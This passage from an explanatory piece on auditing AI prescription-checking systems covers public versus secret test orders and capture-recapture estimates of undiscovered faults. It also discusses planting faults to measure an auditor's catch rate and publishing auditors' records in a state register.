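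The comparison is more helpful on procedure than on content. An encryption algorithm has one correct output for a given key and message, so a laboratory can compare the module's output with a known answer. But there is no published list of correct verdicts for all prescriptions. Validation is also slow compared with the interval between new models, which Taylor puts at about six months, and it can miss serious faults. In 2017 researchers found that a code library in widely used security chips produced weak encryption keys, although some affected products had passed FIPS 140 validation.

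Public tests would still suit the parts of an AI system that have exact answers. A laboratory could check that the prescription company's conventional program blocks every recorded order above a maximum dose, or that its log detects an altered entry. The language model would need tests with secret orders.

### Testing the auditor

An auditor's finding that a system is safe is a claim, and others should be able to refute it if it is wrong. Bauer-Kahan warns that companies may test their models as a performance to reassure the public. Readers can't tell such a performance from a serious audit if the report gives only the conclusion.

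Auditors should at least publish their methods so that other experts can see what they failed to examine, though they can keep the test orders secret. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work.

A second team can then repeat part of the audit without seeing the first team's findings. Biologists use a method for estimating the size of animal populations that also works for faults. If one team finds $n_1$ faults, the other finds $n_2$, and $m$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

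$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the teams find 12 and 10 faults in the prescription company's evidence. If both teams found eight of the same faults, the estimated total is 15, of which they have found 14. If they found only three of the same faults, the estimate is 40, and about 21 faults remain undiscovered. The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will tend to find the obvious faults, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

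Planting faults measures an auditor's catch rate more directly. With the company's help, a regulator could insert ten faults into the evidence, such as a test order copied from the training data or a software version that doesn't match the logs, and remove them afterwards. An auditor who found eight would have a measured catch rate of 80%, but the regulator could be 95% confident only that the true rate was above 49%. If the same auditor found 40 out of 50 over five audits, that lower limit would rise to about 68%. The regulator should also include some sound evidence that looks suspicious, to measure false alarms.

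The state could publish these results in its register of auditors, along with each auditor's past verdicts and any later failures of the kind the auditor had been looking for. California's register will let people report an auditor's misconduct, according to the summary of AB 1405 on CalMatters, but an honest auditor can also be wrong. If an auditor had confirmed that the checker always received the latest kidney result, the enoxaparin case would belong on that auditor's record, where other hospitals could see it before relying on the auditor.
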